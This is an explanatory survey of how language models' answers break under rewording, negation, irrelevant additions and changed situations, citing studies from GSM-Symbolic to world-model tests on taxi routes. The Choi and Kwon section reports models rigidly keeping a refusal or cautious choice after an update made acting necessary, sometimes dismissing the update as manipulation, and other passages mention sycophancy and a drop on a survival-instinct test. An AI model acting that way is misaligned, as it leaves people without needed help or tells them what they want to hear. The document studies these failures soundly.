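On average, they differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Gaps were tiny on simpler items that stated every number. For most models, they were larger when the claim had several parts, even with every number given. They were largest when such a claim came with words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

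Averaging answers over several wordings would reduce some of these gaps but not all. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had gaps of the same average size. When Potash varied the wording, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging would shrink them. Gemini's gaps were more often in the same direction whatever the wording. These estimates come from only 83 comparisons, and Potash asked each wording once, so the scatter includes variation that would occur even if the same wording were repeated.

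The large gaps were useful warnings. When the two routes clearly disagreed, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when they agreed, depending on the model. This is partly because two very different answers can't both be close to the truth.

### Policy statements and the word "not"

The textbook's toy program, which changes "should" to "should not" but keeps the old label, can give badly misleading results. Suppose the test has 100 statements such as "The city should ban cars", all labelled "support". A model that consistently supports these policies answers "support" to the originals and "oppose" to the negated versions. The program reports 100% accuracy on the originals, 0% on the negated versions, and a different answer within every pair. A model that ignores the word "not" answers "support" to both versions, so it scores 100% on each and appears robust.

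The main fix is to reverse the label whenever the program adds "not", and to count an unchanged answer as a failure. The code also has two smaller faults. It looks only for "should" with a lowercase s, so it leaves "Should the city ban cars?" unchanged. It also searches each reply for "support" before "oppose", so it classifies "I do not support a ban" as support.

Even with the right labels, "should not" isn't the strict opposite of "should". Someone who thinks a ban is acceptable but unnecessary could reject both "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars". The strict opposite of the first statement is "It is not the case that the city should ban cars". A model that rejects both "should" and "should not" may therefore be consistent, though accepting both would be a contradiction.

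Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, faced this difficulty when studying language models' political views. They collected 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries. For each, they wrote three paraphrases, a version with "not", and an opposite without "not", made by changing as few words as possible. Models had to agree or disagree with each statement.

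The researchers compared six models with six students on 50 of the statements. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of answers agree beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when the answers tend to be opposite. A consistent person should score high on paraphrases and well below zero on the other two.

| | Paraphrase | Version with "not" | Opposite |
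|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but not on negation. A test with paraphrases alone would have missed the difference.

Under negation, a consistent model's kappa reaches −1 only if the model agrees with half of the original statements. A perfectly consistent model that agreed with 80 out of 100 and reversed every answer under negation would score just −0.47. The models did tend to agree with statements, so their scores probably exaggerate their inconsistency. But this property of kappa can't explain why the two smallest models also did no better than random answers when the researchers counted how many statements passed the negation tests.

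All of these models are several generations old, but the human scores are still useful because they show that even people don't always reverse their answers.

The study also doesn't show whether a model's views change with the language. Ceron and colleagues had the statements in seven original languages but ran the models only on English translations. A test would need bilingual checkers to confirm that each translation keeps the meaning. For example, a translator might turn "the city should ban cars" into "la ville doit interdire les voitures", which could mean that the city must ban them, and more people would disagree with that.

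### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) found that this failure was common. When asked about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named them correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent's name from one of these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question.

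Other explanations are possible for real people. A parent may have several children, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. To rule these out, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". Each tested fact appeared in only one order, in 30 different phrasings. The largest version of GPT-3 had these results:

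| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the question reversed the order, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

The reversal curse is a fault in how models learn facts, and it mostly disappears when the facts are in the prompt. GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that the prompt states in one order. A converse version of the bus question therefore wouldn't reveal the curse, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. To find it, a tester has to ask about facts the model learned in training, without including them in the prompt.

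Later researchers reduced the problem by changing how models are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task and Llama 0%. A new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally with the same total computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more data alone won't remove the curse, because most facts are rare even in a training set as large as the internet, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

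The curse is therefore not inevitable in language models. These experiments don't measure how common it is in the leading models of 2026, which use different training data and methods.

### Rewording medical questions

Rewording could do serious harm in medicine if it changed a diagnosis. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialist medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions. The abstract warns that models "often break down" when sentences change structure. The figures are milder:

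| Version of the question | Valid replies, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% to 99.4% |
| Medical terms replaced | 95.7% to 96.3% |
| Sentences restructured | 93.2% to 94.8% |

Alkaeed's conclusion describes a similar decline as a loss of accuracy, but the main results don't report accuracy separately. They show that rewording led to somewhat fewer valid replies, but they don't show how often it changed a diagnosis.

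Some of the rewording may also have changed the questions. Software chose replacements using similarity scores, and in one example "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) became "stethoscope". Alkaeed acknowledges that the scores can miss a negation, which in a patient's notes may be the difference between chest pain and no chest pain. The study is weak evidence of semantic brittleness and doesn't show how models handle negation.

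### When a different answer is reasonable

One of Alkaeed's examples of a harmless change turns "The nurse administered the drug" into "It was the nurse who administered the drug". Both are true in the same circumstances, but the second suggests that someone had wondered who did it, or had thought it was the doctor. A reader could reasonably reply to it differently, for instance by asking whether there had been a mix-up.

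Questions carry hints like this too. Li and colleagues avoided the form "Is the label not X?" because English speakers can hear it as a leading question. "Isn't this drug safe?" suggests the speaker expects a yes, while "Is this drug dangerous?" suggests a worry, so a helpful reply to it might include more about side effects.

A model's probabilities for an event and its opposite can arguably both be reasonable even if they don't add up to 1, because the wording of a question is evidence. Someone who asks "Will the bridge close this year?" may have heard that it might. Someone who asks "Will the bridge stay open this year?" may have heard the same thing, or may just be planning a trip. If the questions come in separate conversations, the model has slightly different evidence for each, and the rules of probability apply only to estimates based on the same evidence.

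That argument is weak for most tests. It can justify a small difference on a question where the speaker might know something, but the wording would have to be a very strong hint to justify answers of 0.7 and 0.5. It also doesn't apply to questions that the prompt fully answers. If the prompt establishes that a bus arrives at 8:35, the answer is 8:35 however anxiously someone asks. The tone and emphasis of advice can reasonably vary with the wording, but the wording doesn't change whether a drug is safe for a patient.

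A tester can remove most of the hints by giving both versions the same background and matching their forms, as Li and colleagues did with "Is it true that...". People can then answer both versions without seeing them side by side. If they also give conflicting answers, as Ceron's students sometimes did, the fair measure of a model's brittleness is how much more often it contradicts itself than they do.

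## Contextual brittleness from irrelevant additions

A model is contextually brittle if its answer changes when someone adds material that is irrelevant to the question. The addition may be a stray sentence, such as the one about soup in the bus question, a number the calculation doesn't need, the user's nationality or opinion, or pages of unrelated text. Tests for this kind of brittleness are invariance tests, and they only work if the added material is irrelevant.

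A stricter check for irrelevance is to vary the details of the addition, since the right answer can stay the same by chance. Roadworks that add only five minutes don't change the answer, but longer ones would make Anna late. The bus would still arrive at 8:35 if the café served soup on Fridays or not at all.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generate arithmetic problems from graphs that show which quantities depend on which. They can then add distractors (irrelevant additions) at chosen points, knowing that the answer doesn't depend on them. With ordinary text, someone has to judge whether each addition is irrelevant.

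An unrelated fact can even help by showing how to read an ambiguous prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". When a sentence stating that Russia's primary language is Russian came first, the model's top completions included "Spanish".

### Arithmetic with a spare number

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Sunday's total is 2 × 44 = 88, so the answer is

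$$44 + 58 + 88 = 190.$$

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple, includes a problem that asks for a total number of kiwis and mentions that five of them are small. Size doesn't affect the count, so the correct answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

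An earlier test, GSM-IC, used a similar method. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and inserted one sentence just before the question. They generated the sentences from templates, varying the topic, the names and the size of the number, and checked by hand that each was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged.

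In one problem, a bar of soap costs Maria $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. In the added sentence, her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The model now answered $96, $960 and $192 with three different prompting methods.

The main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation. It solved 95% of the original problems by reasoning step by step. The table shows its accuracy on 4,000 variants, about 40 per problem, and the share of problems it solved no matter which sentence was added.

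| Method | Average accuracy | Solved under every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 72.4% | 6% |
| Step by step, told it may ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
| Step by step, majority vote of 20 attempts | 88.1% | 30% |
| Splitting the problem into smaller questions, majority vote of 20 | 93.4% | 45% |

If the errors in the last row had fallen at random over the 40 variants, the model would have solved all 40 variants of only about 7% of problems. It did so for 45%, so its errors were concentrated in certain problems.

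GSM-IC has some weaknesses as a test. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one method had solved, so their set probably includes some lucky successes that almost any edit could undo, which makes the drop look somewhat larger. Some of the added sentences are also odd. In one problem, Jessica is 24 and Claire is 18, and the added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. He would have been 12 then and 14 when Claire was born, so a careful reader might suspect a misprint.

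### GSM-Symbolic and its NoOp set

Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer, like the one about small kiwis. They also made harder problems by adding one or two clauses that do affect the answer. All the prompts included eight worked examples.

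| Model | GSM-Symbolic | Two added clauses that matter | NoOp statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

For every model in the table, adding the irrelevant statement hurt performance more than adding two clauses that made the problem harder. Models often turned the statement into an arithmetic step, for instance by multiplying whenever the word "discount" appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

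The best-known criticism concerns a different part of the study, which compared the original GSM8K problems with versions that had new names and numbers. Accuracy fell there too, but usually by much less. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue that the statistical test treated the original score as exact, although it comes from just 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the alternative test, but they don't think this matters much to their argument. The criticism doesn't affect the NoOp result, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points.

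A better objection to NoOp is that the irrelevant details in some of its questions seem relevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. Nearly every number in a school test matters, so a pupil might reasonably assume that the donations do too. Shi and colleagues cite psychology studies in which irrelevant information also made some children and even adults less accurate.

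The models may also have learned to treat every statement as relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems usually contain only what the solver needs. A model that had learned this could reason well and still make these errors. The researchers showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement, which generally made little difference. These examples might make the errors more likely, because the extra statement is then the only new thing in the question. Examples that contain irrelevant statements are a fairer test of whether examples help, but they didn't help Llama 3 8B or Phi-3, which are both small models. In the GSM-IC study, one such example raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

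### Reasoning models since 2025

Newer reasoning models still lose accuracy on distractor tests. *BanglaMATH* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school mathematics in Bangla, and both lost about 20% of their accuracy when problems contained two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026) compared ordinary and reasoning models on Bangla problems with distractors. The reasoning models did much better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens per problem.

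Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, ran the broadest of these tests, with seven reasoning models and 11 benchmarks. They added a random document, an unrelated chat between a user and an assistant, or a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question's subject without helping to answer it. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models of 2025:

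| Benchmark | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench retail (customer service with software tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

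The harm depends on the task. Gemini's AIME score fell by six percentage points, which is only about two of the test's 30 problems. Its MuSiQue score fell by more than half, but only with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues filtered out passages that helped with the question, but an unhelpful passage can still contradict the correct information. A model that relies on such a passage makes a different mistake from one that subtracts small kiwis from the total.

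The abstract reports drops of up to 80%, which exaggerates the typical effect. That figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model, and compares harmonic means, a type of average that the lowest scores dominate. The model's TauBench retail score fell from an already low 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average over the 11 benchmarks fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random material alone can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. They cite drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but both low scores come from hard negatives. With random documents or chats, the two models scored between 84 and 90. Gemini's score on a test about survival instinct is better evidence for the claim, because it fell from 84.4 to 53.7 after an unrelated chat.

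More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models wrote longer chains of thought about questions with distractors. Models also tend to reason longer on harder questions, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

### Length and distraction

Adding irrelevant text makes a prompt both longer and more distracting, and either change could lower accuracy. A tester can separate the two effects by keeping the length of the added text fixed and varying its content.

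When an addition is short, its content seems to matter most. Every addition in GSM-IC is a single sentence, but code-davinci-002 scored 80.7% when that sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. In GSM-NoOp, one irrelevant statement did more harm than two relevant clauses. In the typo study by Zhu and colleagues, fillers such as "um" lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by only half a point.

The evidence on long additions is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12.4 points on GPQA Diamond with a random document or chat and only slightly more with a hard negative, so most of the loss there didn't depend on the added text resembling the question. On MuSiQue, its score fell about 2 points with random text and 50 with hard negatives. Without additions of equal length, we can't tell from these results how much of the GPQA loss was due to length alone.

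A model can retrieve a fact from a very long text and still reason poorly when that text is in its context. Lee and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5 had near-perfect recall on tests that hide one fact in up to a million tokens, while other researchers have reported "context rot", a decline in performance as people add more material indiscriminately. A better experiment would give the model the same problem with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of neutral text, then repeat it with related but irrelevant text of the same lengths. If both sets of scores fell by similar amounts, length would be the main cause.

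### Patient messages

In medicine, the added or altered material is often information about the patient. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied how such details affect treatment advice. The MIT researchers used 61 cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine changes to each, including swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the tone uncertain or dramatic, and adding typos or spaces. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then answered each version at least three times.

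The table shows how the changes affected advice on whether patients should manage the problem themselves. The figures are percentage-point increases over the unaltered messages, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
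| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Wrongly telling a patient to stay at home could delay treatment. After the researchers added spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

Typos and spaces test for lexical brittleness, while the changes to gender and tone test for contextual brittleness. The tone results are harder to interpret because a language model rewrote the messages, and the dramatic versions were about a tenth longer than the originals. A patient who says the pain is unbearable also gives a doctor some information, even if the diagnosis is the same. Swapping the gender is a cleaner test because it adds almost nothing else. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may respond differently.

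Clinicians may be less easily swayed than models by irrelevant changes. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that changing a message's tone or style did not affect clinicians' judgement in follow-up work that was then under review. Kostić and colleagues cite Ness and colleagues (2024), who added irrelevant and biased details about patients to medical questions and found that some models were highly sensitive to stereotyped information that would not mislead human clinicians.

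### Stated opinions

A user can also add an opinion, such as "My brother says Anna will be late." The brother's opinion doesn't change the bus times, which the question already gives. A model that changes its answer to agree with him shows sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports this weakness in GPT-4o. The model's accuracy on medical questions dropped when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively. The paper advises users to hedge their statements. Hedging may improve the answers, but this advice makes the patient responsible for a fault in the model.

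An opinion is sometimes relevant. For example, a specialist's view is evidence about a diagnosis when the prompt leaves the case uncertain. But it should make no difference in an exam question that already contains all the information needed to answer it.

Tests of this kind should include correct opinions as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and switches to the user's opinion in 30% of the cases where its own answer differs. If every opinion is wrong, the model abandons 24 correct answers and scores 56%. If every opinion is right, it corrects 6 of its 20 errors and scores 86%. A tester who used only correct opinions would conclude that opinions help. The tester should also compare confident opinions with hedged ones to measure how much the model responds to tone.

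### Ignoring context that matters

A model could pass every test so far by ignoring anything added to a question, but it would then also miss additions that matter, such as the roadworks. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, measure this error in decisions about safety. Their additions change the situation, so under the sorting rule they belong with the world-model cases, but they show what goes wrong when a model is too steady.

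In one of their scenarios, a process is writing heavily to a company's file server. A scheduled backup explains the activity, so the cautious choice is to log it and wait. Then an update shows that the process has scrambled over 4,000 files in 90 seconds. Waiting is now harmful, so the right choice is to stop the process immediately.

For their main test, Choi and Kwon used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from PacifAIst, a safety benchmark. They put each dilemma to 12 models with and without an update that changes the best option. For comparison, they did the same with 100 questions from each of two commonsense benchmarks. Their brittleness rate is

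$$P(\text{keeps the old answer after the update} \mid \text{chose that answer before it}).$$

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 dilemmas correctly before the update. Afterwards, it gets 55 of those 90 right, keeps its old answer on 27, and switches to another wrong answer on 8. Its brittleness rate is 27/90, or 30%. The rate excludes the 10 dilemmas the model got wrong at the start. The 8 wrong switches don't count towards it either, because it measures only how often the model keeps its old answer.

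The average rate was 32.4% on the safety dilemmas and 15.1% on the commonsense questions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Safety dilemmas | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |

All 12 models had a higher rate on safety, though Qwen's difference is too small to be meaningful. Choi and Kwon conclude that the brittleness is specific to safety, and they attribute it to rules such as "do not delete user files" that models learn in training and then apply too rigidly. According to 76% of 121 written explanations of failures, the model would refuse that kind of action whatever the situation. Nearly all the explanations showed that the model had taken in the update, except those from Llama 3.1 8B.

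Part of the gap between the two rates may come from how the researchers wrote the updates. The instructions required commonsense updates to have one unambiguous new answer but allowed ethical ambiguity in safety updates. Clear updates are easier to follow, which should lower the commonsense rate, though Choi and Kwon argue that this should, if anything, raise it. Two people checked 88 of the safety updates, with a third settling disagreements, and 94.3% passed. The new answer only had to be a plausible best choice, so the check doesn't rule out dilemmas where keeping the old answer was defensible.

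Some of the persistence may also be reasonable distrust. An attacker who wanted an AI system to do something dangerous might well send it an urgent update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 14 of its 21 explained failures, compared with 2 of 73 for nine other models. Choi and Kwon consider this overgeneralised suspicion, partly because Claude never showed it on the commonsense questions. That is weak evidence, since nobody has much reason to fake an update to a harmless question. Their stronger evidence is that similar failures occurred when the new information came from monitor or sensor readings. But they warn that making models accept updates more readily might make them easier to manipulate.

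### A patient's age or sex

A test that counts every change in medical advice as brittleness would penalise a model for responding correctly to relevant details about the patient. A patient's sex is irrelevant to the treatment of a sprained ankle, but it may be decisive for lower abdominal pain, because a doctor has to consider pregnancy. Age may also be decisive when the question is about a drug dose.

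Gourabathina and colleagues dealt with this by removing cases where sex affects the clinical picture, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. They removed 39 of the 100 cancer cases, 28 of the 175 Reddit questions, and a third of the 2,000 cases in a separate test with simulated conversations.

Such a filter is hard to get right. In one question from the Reddit set, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. Swapping her gender could change the correct answer, even though both men and women have this problem, because a widely used score for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, adds a point for being female. European guidelines dropped that point in 2024, so whether her sex is relevant depends on which guideline the tester follows.

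Before running any model, a tester can ask several clinicians whether the advice should change with the patient's age or sex. The item is an invariance test if they agree that it shouldn't, and a change test if they agree that it should. The set needs both types and should leave out items on which the clinicians disagree.

Another option is to compare models with practising clinicians, as *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) does for changes of gender, style and format. But clinicians' own decisions may be biased. The paper cites research linking gender to disparities in treatment, so a model could match clinicians closely and still treat some patients worse for no medical reason. The clinicians who write the answer key should therefore judge what the advice ought to be rather than report what doctors usually do.

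## World-model brittleness when the situation changes

A model shows world-model brittleness if it answers correctly about a familiar situation but fails when a fact or rule changes slightly. In the bus question, such a model still answers yes after the roadworks delay the bus to 8:55. Repeating the old answer is an error here because this is a change test.

A world model represents the states a situation can be in and how actions or events change them. For the bus question, it would include a departure time, a journey time and an arrival time that depends on both. A system with such a model can work out the effect of roadworks it has never come across. A system that has only learned that questions like this usually have the answer yes gives the same answer to the original question, but it has no way to work out what the roadworks change. Accuracy on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence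 that a system has a world model.

The most exact evidence comes from small models trained on artificial worlds, where researchers know every rule.

### Testing for a world model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the legal moves in each state and where each move leads. Street maps and many board games fit this description.

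A bus ticket that is good for two rides makes a small example. On each trip, the holder either rides (R) or walks (W).

| State | Legal moves | After a ride | After a walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rides left (start) | R, W | One ride left | Two rides left |
| One ride left | R, W | No rides left | One ride left |
| No rides left | W | Not possible | No rides left |

A history is the list of moves so far. RW and WR are different histories, but both leave one ride on the ticket. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, lets us recognise this from the outside. Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation is valid after both or after neither. After either RW or WR, the holder can ride once more but not twice.

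Looking one move ahead isn't always enough to tell two states apart. The ticket has two rides left after WW and one after WR, so riding and walking are legal next moves in both states. The continuation RR distinguishes them because it is valid after WW but not after WR.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. Sequence compression takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. Sequence distinction takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model recognizes the continuations that separate them, meaning those that are valid after one history but not the other. This second test measures recall, the share of truly separating continuations that the model also treats as separating, and precision, the share of continuations the model treats as separating that truly are. Both scores use only the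 shortest separating continuations, which stay valid after one history and become invalid after the other only at their last move.

Suppose a faulty model rejects a ride only when the last two moves were both rides. It fails the compression test on RW and WR because it allows RR after RW but not after WR. In the distinction test on WW and WR, three continuations of up to three moves should separate the histories: RR, WRR and RWR. The model separates them only by RR and allows WRR and RWR after both histories, so its recall is one third. Its precision is 1 because RR is a correct separating continuation.

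Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether a model's preferred next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test can prove little, using a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns of 1,000 spaces and ends only when the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board and its distinction recall is zero.

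### Taxi routes in New York

They then applied the tests to Manhattan. From public taxi records and a map with 4,580 intersections, they built sequences, each with a start, a destination and directions such as north or south-west. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and one from random walks through the streets. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

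By the usual measures, the models had learned the city. For pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to find the taxi's current intersection. The probe was usually right, but the new tests gave much lower scores:

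| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect.

The compression test is strict because a single disagreement in any of the 30 continuations sampled for each pair of histories counted as a failure. If the continuations averaged 50 turns, each pair gave 1,500 chances for a disagreement, and a rate of about one turn in 2,000 would produce a score of 0.50. The random-walk model's score may therefore reflect rare errors, but these are a less likely explanation for the other two models' low distinction scores.

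To see what kind of errors the models made, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route was otherwise impossible. Even for the random-walk model, the map had flyovers across other streets and streets running in directions that contradicted their labels. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

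### Detours

The detour test shows what these faults do in practice. At each step there was a fixed chance that the researchers would replace the model's chosen turn with another legal one, after which the model had to continue to the destination. A route of fewer than 100 turns was always still available. These are the shares of routes that remained valid when the replacement turn was random:

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
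|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks, because only about a third of trips would have included a detour. That estimate assumes a 1% chance of a detour at each turn and roughly 40 turns per trip, the average for the shortest routes in the training data. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

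Nguyen describes world-model brittleness with the example of closed roads, but in this test the streets stay the same and only the taxi's position changes unexpectedly. The test therefore doesn't show how any of the models would respond to a closed street. Training data made up of efficient routes rarely includes a driver heading away from the destination. The random-walk model's training data includes many such routes, and that model handled detours well despite its imperfect map. So the test shows gaps in the training data as much as the lack of a map.

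These transformers were trained from scratch on taxi directions, so the result doesn't automatically apply to general language models. A general model has been trained on text about cities, can use a description of a closure in its prompt, and can reason in words before it answers.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a version of their tests on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. For the compression test, they gave a model two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further statement could be true. The model failed on a pair of clue sets if its verdicts differed on any of up to five statements. GPT-4 scored 0.21, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53. If the statements were independent, GPT-4's score would mean conflicting verdicts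 on about 27% of them. That is still a high rate for such a small world, but the failures could also come from sensitivity to how the clues were worded. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also predict a world accurately but fail on a new question about it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Kepler could predict planets' orbits from their elliptical shape. Newton's law of gravitation explained that shape and also answered questions that Kepler's ellipses couldn't, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet.

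A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The model was then trained a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining positions were poor.

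For a larger test, they trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The true law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

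They also used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. They retrained the model separately on each of 100 small made-up datasets in which the answer depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A model that had organised its knowledge around those quantities should give similar answers for similar values, but this one often didn't.

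In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't say what they were. Most of the models' predictions of the other forces were poor. The models had surely seen Newton's law in training, and anyone who recognised the numbers as forces could have calculated the rest from just one, because the masses don't change. So the models probably failed to recognise that the law applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, which is too few to support much more than that.

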